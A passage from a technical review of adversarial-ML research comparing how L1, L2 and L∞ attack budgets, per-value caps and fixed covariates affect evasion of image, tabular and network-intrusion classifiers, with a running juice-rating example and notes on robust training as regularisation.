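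| Images and network | Attack | Cap | Success without cap | Success with cap | Effective support multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | APGD | 16/255 | 96.0% | 92.7% | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SLIDE | 32/255 | 90.8% | 88.6% | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | APGD | 2/255 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | APGD | 4/255 | 89.0% | 85.0% | 8.4 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | APGD | 4/255 | 63.5% | 67.3% | 7.5 |

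They chose the caps to keep at least 95 percent of the original success, so the 97 percent is less informative than how tight the caps could be. The median cap was 8/255, about 3 percent of a value's range, and it rose to 32/255 when they required 99 percent.

The capped attacks might have looked less concentrated only because they used less of the budget. To check this, Shirian and colleagues took the L1 size of each successful capped perturbation from APGD and SLIDE and used it as the budget for the uncapped attack on the same image. On CIFAR-10, APGD's median largest change was 0.31 without the cap and 0.06 with it, while the effective support rose from 37 to 90 with the cap. On ImageNet, the effective support rose from 215 to 1,770 with the cap. The same total change can therefore fool these networks whether it is concentrated or spread out, so concentrating an L1 attack is often convenient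 for the attacker but not necessary.

The capped attacks are still far from dense. An effective support of 90 is about 3 percent of the 3,072 values in a small image, and 1,770 is about 1 percent of the values in a photograph of the usual size for these networks. An attacker who loses the most useful pixels moves to the next most useful ones and leaves most of the image unchanged.

A success rate also doesn't measure how much the cap weakened the attack. If a network's output has to move by 1 to change the classification and the uncapped attack could move it by 3, a cap that removes half of the shift doesn't affect the success rate. Most of the uncapped attacks on small images succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, so many could probably move the output further than they needed to. When the budget was halved, the tightest acceptable cap was looser in 10 of the 18 settings and the same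 in the other eight, as one would expect if spare budget helps the attacker succeed despite the cap.

### Clipping a finished attack

Shirian and colleagues also tried a cruder way of imposing the cap. They ran the attack without it and then cut every change down to the allowed size. The comparison used 4,750 CIFAR-10 images and a cap of 16/255.

| Attack | Clipped after finishing | Searched within the cap | Difference |
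|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 46.7% | about 92% | 45 points |
| FMN | 3.8% | about 92% | 88 points |

Both methods keep perturbations within the same limits, but clipping leaves part of the budget unused, as in the earlier example with limited ranges. Clipping probably affects FMN more because FMN searches for a perturbation that only just changes the classification, so almost any reduction restores the original classification.

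The juice producer example shows the same effect. With weights of (3, 2, 1, 0.5) and an L1 budget of 1, the best attack raises sugar by 1 and shifts the estimate by 3. If the agency caps each change at 0.5, clipping this attack reduces the shift to 1.5. A producer who plans for the cap raises sugar and acidity by 0.5 each and shifts the estimate by 2.5.

Defenders can easily make the clipping mistake when they test protection on recorded attacks. If past producers falsified only sugar, replacing the declared sugar with the laboratory value seems to remove the whole shift, but an adaptive producer could still achieve two thirds of it by falsifying acidity.

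A failed search can also mislead the defender. In the table, two capped attacks did better than their uncapped versions, although every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap. On the ImageNet network ViT-B/16, APGD succeeded 63.5 percent of the time without a cap and 78.8 percent with a cap of 32/255, so the uncapped search must have missed perturbations that would have worked. On ResNet-50, Shirian and colleagues ran APGD five times from different starting points and kept the best result for each image, which cut the capped attack's lead over the uncapped one from 4 percentage points to 2. If an agency runs one sparse attack and it fails, the reason may be a weak search rather than a robust predictor.

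Limiting how much each value can change is also different from preventing any change to a few values. The experiment is direct evidence that attacks can succeed without large changes to individual pixels, but only indirect evidence that they can succeed without changing particular pixels.

### Networks trained to resist attacks

The results were less uniform for four networks other researchers had trained on attacked images. APGD and SLIDE, with caps of 32/255 and 64/255, kept 95 percent of their success against Croce and Hein's network, which was trained to resist L1 attacks. Both needed a cap of 64/255 to do the same against a network trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. Against two networks trained on L∞ attacks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, APGD did not keep 95 percent of its success under any of the caps.

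A likely reason is that training on L∞ attacks makes a network insensitive to small changes, however many there are. Tramèr and Boneh's network for handwritten digits did this with learned thresholds. An L1 attacker then needs large changes, which a cap on the size of each change rules out.

The two attacks gave different results, however. SLIDE's success rate against the ImageNet network did not fall with a cap of only 4/255. But even without the cap, SLIDE had succeeded on just 6 percent of the images (about 44), compared with 21 percent for APGD, so it may have found only the easiest images to attack. Success rates against the L1-trained and jointly trained networks were also low, between 8 and 13 percent, so these results cover a small and unusual group of images.

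### Norms between L1 and L2

L1 and L2 are two members of a family of norms,

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

and $p$ can take any value between 1 and 2. For a linear predictor, the best attack follows from the same reasoning as before. At the optimum, the gain from a further change to each covariate must be in proportion to the budget it uses, so $|w_i|$ is proportional to $|\delta_i|^{p-1}$, and

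$$|\delta_i| \;\propto\; |w_i|^{1/(p-1)} .$$

At $p = 2$ the changes are proportional to the weights, and at $p = 1.5$ to their squares. As $p$ falls towards 1, the exponent on the weights grows without limit and the change concentrates on the covariate with the largest weight. On the juice sheet, the effective support is 2.96 at $p = 2$, 2.07 at $p = 1.5$, 1.41 at $p = 1.25$ and 1 at $p = 1$. In theory, attacks should therefore become steadily sparser as $p$ falls from 2 to 1.

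Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, attacked nine image classifiers on four datasets, with $p$ going from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. The same budget allows different perturbations in different norms, so they set the budget separately for every norm, network and dataset, at the level where accuracy fell to a third of its normal value. This makes the attacks equally damaging, whereas Arce and colleagues compared two attacks with the same $\varepsilon$ and did not equalize their damage.

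They used two measures of sparsity that give little weight to tiny changes. The Hoyer measure is a rescaled version of the effective support. For $N$ values it equals

$$\frac{\sqrt{N} - \sqrt{S_{\text{eff}}}}{\sqrt{N} - 1},$$

which is 1 if a single value changes and 0 if all change equally. The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, sorts the changes by size and measures how unequal they are. For the juice producer's L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, the Hoyer measure is 1, 0.28 and 0, and the Gini index is 0.75, 0.33 and 0. (With four values, the Gini index can't exceed 0.75.)

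They also measured smoothness, or how gradually a perturbation varies from one pixel to the next, in three ways. Two measures are based on how much the perturbation changes when they blur it or filter out its fine detail. The third is based on how well the slopes at neighbouring pixels predict each pixel's value.

Smoothness rose with $p$ until $p$ reached about 1.4, then levelled off, while sparsity generally fell, most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. To find a compromise, Eilers and colleagues rescaled all five measures to run from 0 to 1 and chose the $p$ that maximized the lowest one. The best values of $p$ were mostly between 1.3 and 1.5, at around 1.3 for convolutional networks and usually higher for transformers.

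This does not make 1.3 to 1.5 a good range for an attacker who falsifies a data sheet, because the compromise depends on smoothness across neighbouring pixels. The columns of a data sheet have no such arrangement, so sugar could be listed next to acidity or alcohol without changing anything.

Their result for sparsity alone is more relevant and more surprising. Both sparsity measures peaked near $p = 1.3$, which the linear formula gives no reason to expect. For adversarially trained networks, this peak was the highest value anywhere between 1 and 2. Eilers and colleagues mainly blame a change of algorithm, since they used APGD at $p = 1$ and Auto-Frank-Wolfe from $p = 1.01$ upwards. That could explain a jump between 1 and 1.01, but not a peak at 1.3, where the algorithm is the same on either side. Range limits may contribute, because once a pixel reaches black or white, the attacker has to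 change others. The search may also work less well near 1, where they report numerical instability for values of $p$ below 1.01.

The paper contradicts itself on which algorithm gives the sparser attacks at the join. One sentence names APGD, but in the analysis that follows, which counts changed pixels, Auto-Frank-Wolfe's attacks are sparser for most networks. Either way, two attacks with almost the same budget constraint differ noticeably in shape because of how they search. The search method may also have affected the shape of the printed L1 attack on the wine.

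Eilers and colleagues found that attacks with $p$ close to 1 had to change almost the whole image against adversarially trained networks. Shirian and colleagues found that some trained networks force L1 attackers to make large changes. These findings may well be compatible, because an attack on a resistant network could need changes that are both large and numerous. The experiments also used different budgets. Eilers and colleagues raised the budget until accuracy collapsed, and an attacker with a very large budget has to change more pixels once the best ones reach their limits. Shirian and colleagues kept the budget small and examined the few attacks that succeeded.

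### Counting altered covariates in tables

*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) reported an early set of measurements on tabular data. It counted how many covariates each of several L∞ and L2 attacks altered on average against three simple classifiers. The table leaves out an L2 attack on one classifier, where it mostly failed.

| Dataset | Covariates | Of which numerical | Altered by L∞ attacks | Altered by L2 attacks |
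|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 8 | 7.4–7.6 | 7.4–8.0 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 30 | 29.8–30.0 | 29.8–30.0 |
| Adult (income) | 12 | 4 | 3.7 | 3.1–4.7 |
| German Credit | 20 | 5 | 4.3–4.4 | 4.3–6.0 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 11 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.8–4.0 |

On the two purely numerical datasets, both kinds of attack changed nearly every covariate, as the theory predicts. The attacks on the other three datasets look sparse mainly because of how the data represent categories. Each possible category has its own entry, which is 1 if it applies and 0 otherwise. Moving these entries by 0.3, the limit for the L∞ attacks, turns 1 and 0 into 0.7 and 0.3, so the original category still has the larger value. The attacks therefore altered mostly numerical covariates. An applicant who can change a category by ticking another box is not restricted in this way.

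These counts also don't show how unevenly the L2 attacks spread their changes. The paper reports the average L2 size and the average largest change to a single covariate. Dividing the second by the first and squaring the result roughly estimates the largest change's share of the squared L2 size. For logistic regression on Diabetes, that share is about 59 percent under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises L2 size, even though the attack altered all eight covariates. On Breast Cancer it is about 18 percent.

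With these shares, the residual-shift formula predicts that freezing the most altered covariate would leave an L2 attacker with about 64 percent of the original shift on Diabetes and 91 percent on Breast Cancer. These estimates are rough because they use averages over many patients and ignore range limits. Still, protecting one covariate can help much more on one dataset than on another, even when L2 attacks alter almost every covariate on both.

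A careful reader would notice that some of the records had been altered. In one COMPAS case, an L2 attack called DeepFool changed a man's age from 80 to 18 and his prior offences from 0 to 38, but left him in the age category "Greater than 45". In a Diabetes case, it raised a patient's body mass index from about 30 to almost 60.

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark, tested five attacks on four types of model and eleven datasets, including the white wine data. On purely numerical data, L∞ attacks changed about 80 to 100 percent of the covariates, DeepFool changed between 17 and 80 percent, and the Carlini–Wagner attack changed between 0 and 74 percent.

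He and colleagues conclude that L2 attacks pick out the most influential covariates. This is doubtful, since an L2 attack on a linear predictor should change every covariate with nonzero weight. Many of the low counts of altered covariates may instead come from failed attacks. For logistic regression on one dataset, the Carlini–Wagner attack altered no covariates and its average perturbation size was zero. He and colleagues also describe this attack as unreliable, sometimes barely more successful than random noise.

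Also, at least one L∞ attack did not stay within its stated limit. Changing each of the eleven covariates by at most 0.3 gives a perturbation with an L2 size of at most $0.3\sqrt{11} \approx 0.99$, but He and colleagues report an average L2 size of 1.33 for projected gradient descent on white wine.

He et al. also measured how often altered wines stood out, which is more useful to a rating agency. They counted an altered record as an outlier if its Mahalanobis distance exceeded a statistical threshold. For white wine, this flagged 98 to 100 percent of the records altered by L∞ attacks and 30 to 73 percent of those altered by L2 attacks. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) likewise shows an L∞ attack pushing records visibly outside the normal pattern of the Adult data, and attributes this to norm budgets not accounting for correlations. Dense attacks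 may therefore be hard to stop by freezing one covariate but easy to detect by checking whether a record's values fit together, at least if the attacker doesn't try to pass that check.

Attackers who try to change few covariates can often do so. Ben-Tov and colleagues built an attack that first finds a perturbation that works and then restores as many covariates as it can to their original values. The second stage undid up to half of the changes, and the attack needed to alter 15 to 30 percent of the covariates on average, which would be two or three on a sheet with eleven. Because this attack deliberately reduces the number of changes, its sparsity is not evidence about whether an L1 budget makes attacks sparse.

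None of these counts comes from an L1 attack. The only direct comparison of L1 and L2 attacks on tabular data appears to be by Arce and colleagues, who attacked a single wine under both norms.

### From thousands of pixels to a dozen covariates

The linear model shows why a cap might cost an attacker little on images and much more on a short table. Suppose the cap lets the attacker spend the whole L1 budget on $k = B/c$ covariates. The best attack then moves the $k$ most influential covariates by $c$ each, and compared with the uncapped attack it keeps

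$$\frac{\text{average of the } k \text{ largest absolute weights}}{\text{largest absolute weight}}$$

of the shift. An image has thousands of values, and neighbouring pixels often carry much the same information, so the hundredth most influential value may be almost as useful as the first. On the juice sheet, the attacker keeps 83 percent when the cap forces two changes and 54 percent when it forces four. For the wine, taking the printed L2 attack as a guide to the weights, a cap of a third of the budget would leave about 64 percent.

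An agency therefore can't use the image experiments to estimate how much it would gain by protecting sugar or density. The gain depends on how quickly influence falls from one covariate to the next in its own data, and on whether several covariates can substitute for one another. A table with many near-duplicate covariates, such as thirty measurements of the same tumour, may behave more like an image.

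All values in an image share one unit, but in tabular data the choice of units can change which covariate a sparse attack selects. Pixels also have no separate prices or owners, and people don't protect an image by verifying individual pixels.

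## Experiments with attackers who control only some covariates

In network traffic, attackers control what their own computer sends and when, but the computer under attack sends the replies. A detector that reads traffic in both directions therefore uses some covariates that the attacker can't directly change. Experiments on such detectors come close to a direct test of protecting covariates, because the trained predictor stays the same, some covariates keep their original values, and the attacker searches for changes to the rest.

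How much a defender can learn from such an experiment depends on whether the predictor relied on the fixed covariates and whether the attacker accounted for the restriction when designing the attack. The clipping experiments on images showed that deleting forbidden changes from a finished attack makes a defence look better than it is.

### Intrusion detectors with 40 of 82 covariates fixed

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained four detectors on CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of recorded network traffic. Each row uses 82 numbers to describe one flow, an exchange between two computers. Zaro let the attacker alter 42 of them: the number, size and timing of the packets the attacker sends, the duration of the flow, and totals and rates for the whole flow. The 40 fixed covariates include the statistics on replies, the protocol and the counts of TCP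 flags, which open, acknowledge and close connections. Zaro chose the 42 alterable covariates by whether the attacker controls them, without considering how much the detectors relied on each one.

The attack budget was an L∞ limit on a standardised logarithmic scale. With a budget of 0.2, the attacker can roughly double a typical covariate, and with 0.5 they can multiply it by about five. Zaro considers the larger budget a stress test rather than a realistic attack. Every attack searched only among the 42 open covariates, so the attacker planned around the restriction.

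The table shows the share of malicious flows each detector caught with its threshold set to flag about 1 percent of harmless traffic. It gives the result of the most damaging attack for each budget.

| Detector | Unaltered flows | Attack, ε = 0.2 | Attack, ε = 0.5 | Random changes, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
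| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 18.7% | 96.7% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 66.7% | 98.8% |

For the two tree-based detectors, Zaro also solved the evasion problem exactly on a sample of flows, using the method of Kantchelian and colleagues. This proved that, at a budget of 0.5, the random forest would still detect at least 98.8 percent of these flows after any permitted change, and XGBoost at least 99.3 percent. A better search could therefore hardly improve on the attacks in the table.

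Zaro never ran the attacks with the attacker able to change all 82 covariates, so this does not prove that the trees resisted the attacks because some covariates were fixed. Zaro suspects that many of the trees' splits use replies and flags, but did not check.

The experiments in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* are partly comparable. They use traffic from the same collection and also include XGBoost, but they let the attacker change every covariate. At a budget of 0.3, the attack changed the prediction for at least 38 percent of the rows that XGBoost had classified correctly, even though the attacker optimised against a substitute network instead of XGBoost.

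The XGBoost model in this comparison was also trained on far fewer rows than Zaro's, 2,000 compared with about 120,000. The attack budget applied to standardised values without a log transform. If a covariate has a few enormous values, 0.3 standard deviations can be many times its typical value, so the attacker may have been able to make much larger changes.

The comparison also excluded seven covariates before training because a single threshold on any one of them could classify more than 97 percent of rows correctly. Four of these describe the size of replies, and Zaro's attacker can't change them. Zaro's detectors therefore had fixed covariates that were almost sufficient for the task, whereas the comparison's detectors did not have them. This fits Zaro's explanation, although a particular detector does not necessarily rely on a covariate that predicts well.

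Zaro's attacker could make some changes that a real one couldn't. The open covariates include the size of the largest packet in either direction, which an attacker can't reduce if that packet is a reply. Many altered flows were also inconsistent, for example because the bytes per second no longer equalled the total bytes divided by the duration. Zaro repeated most of the attacks with such quantities recomputed after every step, and the results barely changed. At a budget of 0.5, the convolutional network caught 20.7 percent of the altered flows instead of 18.7 percent.

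A real attacker might be able to influence some of the covariates that Zaro held fixed, because a computer that receives different requests may send different replies.

### Restricting values instead of covariates

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, tested a boosted-tree intrusion detector with four covariates: the protocol, the state of the connection, the bytes sent and the longest gap between packets sent. They chose these covariates because they were useful for classification. The attacker could change all four, but in some tests the altered records had to contain valid values, such as whole numbers of bytes and exactly one protocol.

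These rules seemed to help a great deal. The HopSkipJump attack changed the detector's prediction for 81.8 percent of flows without the rules and 42.9 percent with them. For Boundary Attack, the rate fell from 68.8 to 9.4 percent. However, Silva and colleagues applied the rules to these two attacks only after the search had finished. A third attack, A2PM, which accounts for the covariates' types and ranges when changing their values, changed the prediction for 89.2 percent of flows.

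Switching a record from one category to another adds 2 to the distance measure, and the reported distance for A2PM was 2.05. A2PM therefore probably switched either the protocol or the connection state in a typical altered record, and changed the two numerical covariates only slightly.

Zaro treats the protocol and the flags as outside the attacker's control. If the attacker here also cannot change the protocol and connection state, fixing them might remove much of what made A2PM successful. Silva and colleagues tested an attacker with full control of four useful covariates but did not run the attack with those two fixed, so their results don't measure how well protecting some of the covariates works.

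### Two experiments from 2020

Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020), in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, studied attackers who can't change what they call immutable features, such as a customer's history of financial transactions, a patient's blood type or the size of a property. They attacked neural networks trained on three datasets: loan applications, intensive-care records and Airbnb listings. At each step, the attack selected the covariate with the most effect on the prediction among those the attacker could change, then adjusted it together with those already selected.

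They then submitted the altered records to tree-based models trained on the same data. The last column gives the results when they selected covariates by the trees' importance ranking instead of the network's gradients.

| Dataset | Covariates | Fixed | Success against the network | Average number changed | Success against boosted trees | Same, using the trees' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
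| Loans | 52 | 22 | 98.2% | 2.3 | 38% | 44% |
| Intensive care | 126 | 81 | 94.4% | 3.5 | 27% | 36% |
| Airbnb prices | 157 | 48 | 99.8% | 5.3 | 14% | 30% |

Even with 81 of 126 covariates fixed, the attack fooled the network almost every time and changed only three or four covariates on average. On the Airbnb data, an attack succeeded if it moved the predicted price away from the true price by roughly a factor of two. About four of the five changes were to categorical covariates, most of which record whether a property has a particular amenity. A host who can't falsify the size of a flat could therefore still double or halve its estimated price by misreporting a few amenities.

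The budget in these attacks limited the number of changes but not their size, except that values had to stay within each covariate's range. In the loan data, the average total change to numerical covariates divided by the average number changed is about 10. If the unit is one standard deviation, as the way the data were prepared suggests, a lender would notice many of these changes. The high success rates therefore don't show how much the fixed covariates would help against an attacker who has to keep each change small.

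The lower success rates against trees are also hard to interpret, because Mathov and colleagues calculated the size of each change using the network even when they selected covariates by the trees' ranking. An attacker who optimised both the choice of covariates and the size of each change against the trees could do better. Still, the trees' ranking alone raised the success rate on all three datasets, including from 24 to 61 percent against a single decision tree trained on the intensive-care data.

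Mathov and colleagues fixed covariates because they are hard to change in real life, and did not report whether the networks relied on them. They count height and home address as immutable, but an applicant can lie about either on an application form. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* also counts covariates such as gender as immutable on ethical grounds, because changing them to influence a loan decision would exhibit bias. A dishonest applicant has no reason to follow this rule, so these covariates are protected only if someone checks them.

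Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, examined how few covariates an attacker needs. Their attacks caused more than 95 percent of the altered flows in two network traffic datasets to be misclassified, about as many as for images. They had expected network traffic to be harder to attack because its covariates must obey the rules of internet protocols. When the attacker controlled only five randomly chosen covariates, the attack still succeeded about half of the time.

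A success rate of one half in such a test doesn't show that protecting the most influential covariates would fail, even though most of them would usually be out of the attacker's reach. Suppose a detector has 40 covariates, and an attacker can fool it by changing any one of five particular covariates but can't fool it with the other 35. Five covariates drawn at random include at least one of the five useful ones 51 percent of the time, and protecting those five would stop every attack. If instead any five covariates are enough to fool the detector on half of the flows, protecting the top five would stop far fewer attacks. The average success rate over random draws is about the same in both cases, but the results for each draw could distinguish them.

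In both experiments, attackers could succeed even when some covariates were fixed, whereas in Zaro's, attackers almost never made the trees predict wrongly. One likely reason is that the 2020 attacks limited how many covariates changed, while Zaro limited how much each could change. An attacker who controls only a few weakly influential covariates can compensate by changing them a lot, unless the size of each change is limited.

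### Attacks that avoid or seek the important covariates

LowProFool, an attack by Ballet and colleagues, penalises changes to important covariates. In their illustration, a loan applicant misstates the number of pets instead of the salary. The results partly show how well an attack would work if a defender protected the most important covariates, but no covariate was fixed, so the attack could still change the important ones at a penalty.

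LowProFool's perturbations were on average 1.7 times as long as DeepFool's, but on three of the four datasets the altered application was still close to the original. The average perturbation was 60 percent smaller than the distance between an applicant and the nearest other applicant.

For a linear predictor, if protection makes the smallest successful perturbation 1.7 times as long, an attacker with a fixed budget can achieve only 1/1.7, or 59 percent, of the original shift. But LowProFool's penalties may be stricter or weaker than protecting the top covariates. The table compares the perturbations on the juice sheet with weights of (3, 2, 1, 0.5), assuming that the penalties are proportional to the weights and the producer needs a shift of 1.5.

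| Attack | Sugar | Acidity | Clarity | Colour | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.316 | 0.211 | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.40 |
| Penalties proportional to weights | 0.125 | 0.188 | 0.375 | 0.750 | 0.87 |
| Sugar fixed | 0 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.65 |

The penalised attack still changes sugar, which protection would prevent. It also avoids acidity, which the producer could change freely if the agency protected only sugar. In this example, avoiding acidity lengthens the attack more than changing sugar shortens it, so the penalised attack is longer than the one with sugar fixed. With a different predictor it could be shorter.

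LowProFool also measures importance by correlation with the outcome, which Mathov and colleagues consider a poor model of expert knowledge. It can therefore change an influential covariate with little penalty if that covariate is weakly correlated with the outcome, but a defender who ranked covariates by influence would have protected it. So the results are more informative about a defender who ranks covariates by correlation.

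Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, took the opposite approach. Their attack ranks covariates by SHAP values, estimates of the Shapley values described earlier, and is more likely to change the higher-ranked ones. It has access only to the predicted class. Its success rates were between 95 and 100 percent in tests on eight models and five datasets. FIGA, an attack described by He and colleagues, also changes the most influential covariates.

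The success rates against RoBERTa, a language model that had not been trained for the task, are weaker evidence than those against models trained for their tasks, because RoBERTa classified only 22 to 53 percent of the records correctly before the attack. Against XGBoost, one of the trained models, the attack succeeded 95.8 percent of the time on credit-card applications.

Kazoom and colleagues compare this with a success rate of 96.8 percent for LowProFool against a neural network, so avoiding the important covariates appears about as effective as seeking them. But the two attacks targeted different models, and the comparison lists DeepFool's success rate as 79.8 percent, while Ballet and colleagues found it to be about 100 percent on each of their datasets. The main results for the SHAP attack also omit perturbation sizes, so we can't tell whether using important covariates let the attacker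 make smaller changes, as the linear theory predicts.

The SHAP attack doesn't consistently favour important covariates, either. After it finds a record that fools the model, it tries to bring that record closer to the original, using a distance that gives more weight to changes in important covariates. The final perturbation may therefore depend less on the top covariates than the attack's selection method suggests.

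The attacker could change every covariate in these tests. A high success rate when the attacker can change the most influential covariates shows that the models are vulnerable, but a defender who protects those covariates needs to know how often the same attack succeeds without changing them.

### How much risk remains

The number of fixed covariates is a poor guide to the remaining risk. With the same 40 covariates fixed and a budget of 0.5, more than 80 percent of malicious flows got past Zaro's convolutional network, but less than 1 percent got past XGBoost. When the budget was reduced to 0.2, only 9 percent got past the convolutional network. An agency that decides which covariates to protect therefore has to test its own predictor at several budgets, including some larger than it expects attackers to have.

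The evidence also doesn't show that the most influential covariates are the best ones to protect. Zaro, like Mathov and colleagues, fixed covariates considered outside the attacker's control, while Sheatsley and colleagues let the attacker change only a few randomly chosen covariates. None of them compared their choice with fixing the most influential covariates. The wine tests with seven known covariates varied which ones the attacker used, but they restricted the attacker's knowledge rather than their control.

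Zaro's exact search could provide the missing comparison for tree-based detectors. One could run it at the same budgets with all 82 covariates open to change, with the ten most influential fixed, and with ten random ones fixed. If fixing the ten most influential reduced evasion much more than fixing ten at random, that would be direct evidence for the defence. If evasion stayed high in both cases, attackers would have too many substitute covariates for protecting a few to make much difference.

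Such a test would still cover only attackers who disguise a kind of attack that the detector was trained on. Zaro also retrained the detectors with one of six attack families left out and measured how many flows from that family they caught. On average, the random forest caught 76 percent, XGBoost 40 percent, the convolutional network 26 percent and the transformer 23 percent. An attacker who switches to a new kind of attack can also change the replies that the detector analyzes, so covariates that the attacker can't rewrite directly may not provide the same protection.

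## Training the predictor to rely less on exposed covariates

If the juice agency can't afford a laboratory, it can still train its predictor to rely less on declared sugar, which reduces what a producer gains by overstating it.

### Robust training as a penalty on the weights

In robust training, the agency chooses the weights that give the smallest error after an attacker has done as much damage as the budget allows. For a linear predictor, an attacker can move the estimate by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. If the predictor is off by $r$ on an honest sheet, the worst error on the altered sheet is therefore $|r| + \varepsilon\|w\|_*$. Averaged over the training sheets, the agency minimises

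$$\text{average } |r| + \varepsilon\|w\|_* .$$

This is the ordinary error plus a penalty on large weights. Statisticians have long added such penalties for a different reason, to stop a model from fitting noise, and call this regularisation. Robust training and regularisation match exactly here because the error is an absolute value. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) examines when the two coincide in linear regression.

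*Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) proved a similar result for classifiers. A support vector machine (SVM) gives each sample a score $w \cdot x + b$ and predicts one of two classes, $1$ or $-1$, from the score's sign. Its loss on a sample of class $y$ is $\max(1 - y(w \cdot x + b),\, 0)$, which is zero if the score has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. If an attacker can divide a total budget $c$ among all the training samples, and no linear classifier gets every training sample right, the worst-case total loss is the ordinary loss plus $c\|w\|_*$.

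The proof uses the fact that, for any weights, at least one training sample is on the wrong side. Its loss is positive and rises one for one as its score gets worse, so an attacker who uses the whole budget on that sample adds $c\|w\|_*$ to the total. No other way of dividing the budget adds more, because a sample's loss never rises faster than its score worsens.

In an evasion attack, each attacker has a separate budget, so a shared budget is an odd model of a thousand producers who each falsify one sheet. Xu and colleagues reject separate budgets as too pessimistic, which is reasonable for random noise but less so for attackers. With separate budgets, the worst loss on a sample is $\max(1 - y(w \cdot x + b) + \varepsilon\|w\|_*,\, 0)$. The same dual norm now appears inside the maximum instead of as a separate penalty term, so samples that the classifier gets right by a wide margin no longer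 contribute.

The best penalty therefore depends on the attacker's norm. The agency should penalise the largest weight (an L∞ penalty) against an L1 attacker, the Euclidean length of the weights (L2) against an L2 attacker, and the sum of their absolute values (L1) against an L∞ attacker. Suppose the four covariates on the juice sheet are independent and each has a variance of 1. With squared error, the L∞ penalty cuts the largest weights to a common ceiling, the L2 penalty shrinks all weights by the same factor, and the L1 penalty shrinks each by the same amount and sets the smallest to zero. In the table, each penalty is strong enough to raise the mean squared error on honest sheets by 1, and the attacker has a budget of 1.

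| Penalty | Weights | L1 attacker's shift | L2 attacker's shift | L∞ attacker's shift | L1 shift with sugar frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2, 1, 0.5) | 3 | 3.77 | 6.5 | 2 |
| L∞ | (2, 2, 1, 0.5) | 2 | 3.04 | 5.5 | 2 |
| L2 | (2.21, 1.47, 0.74, 0.37) | 2.21 | 2.77 | 4.78 | 1.47 |
| L1 | (2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0) | 2.5 | 2.96 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Each penalty works best against the attacker it matches. The last column shows why this defence works badly with protection. An agency that evens out its weights against L1 attackers gains nothing by testing sugar afterwards, because acidity is now just as useful to the producer. If it had tested sugar and kept its original weights, the L1 shift would also have been 2, with no loss of accuracy.

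### Five classifiers under attack

Demontis and colleagues tested this theory on five versions of the SVM that differ only in their penalty:

| Version | Penalty on the weights |
|---|---|
| Standard | $\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|_2^2$ |
| Infinity-norm | $\|w\|_\infty$ |
| 1-norm | $\|w\|_1$ |
| Elastic-net | $(1-\lambda)\|w\|_1 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$ |
| Octagonal | $(1-\rho)\|w\|_1 + \rho\|w\|_\infty$ |

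They proposed the octagonal penalty to get a classifier with many zero weights, which runs faster on a phone, without leaving a few large weights that a sparse attacker could exploit. By the duality argument, it is also the right penalty against an attacker who has both a small L∞ budget for small changes to every covariate and an L1 budget for larger changes.

They describe each classifier by two numbers. Sparsity $S$ is the fraction of weights equal to zero. Evenness is

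$$E = \frac{\|w\|_1}{d\,\|w\|_\infty},$$

where $d$ is the number of covariates. It is 1 if all weights are equally large and $1/d$ if only one is not zero. The original juice weights have an evenness of 0.54, and the L∞ penalty in the earlier table raises it to 0.69.

For the spam test, they used 200 words chosen for how well they separate spam from legitimate email, and the attacker could add or remove words. For the PDF test, they used counts of 114 keywords, which the attacker could only increase, up to the highest count in the training data. For each test, they drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious samples, trained on half, and attacked the malicious samples in the other half with full knowledge of the classifier. They repeated this five times. They chose the strength of each penalty to maximise a sum of accuracy, evenness and sparsity on the training data, with extra weight on evenness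 in the spam test.

They measured how well each classifier separated the two classes as the attacker changed more words or keywords, using only thresholds with a low false-alarm rate. The infinity-norm SVM degraded least in both tests, as the theory predicts for sparse attacks. The octagonal SVM remained reasonably secure with far more zero weights.

On the PDF data, the octagonal SVM resisted attacks better than the standard SVM even though its weights were less even. Demontis and colleagues explain that evenness does not distinguish between adding and removing keywords, while their attacker could only add them. Adding a keyword helps the attacker only if its weight counts towards "legitimate", so large weights that count towards "malicious" do no harm. A defender should therefore even out only the weights that an attacker can exploit.

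The third test used handwritten digits, with the attacker trying to make a 9 look like an 8. It compared all five classifiers on one image, under a sparse attack with an L1 budget of 2,000 grey levels and a dense attack with an L2 budget of 250. The infinity-norm and octagonal SVMs held up better against the sparse attack, and the standard and elastic-net SVMs against the dense one. The study used the dense attack only in this test, so the evidence that the standard SVM is the better choice against L2 attacks is thin, because it comes from a single image.

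### When few covariates carry the information

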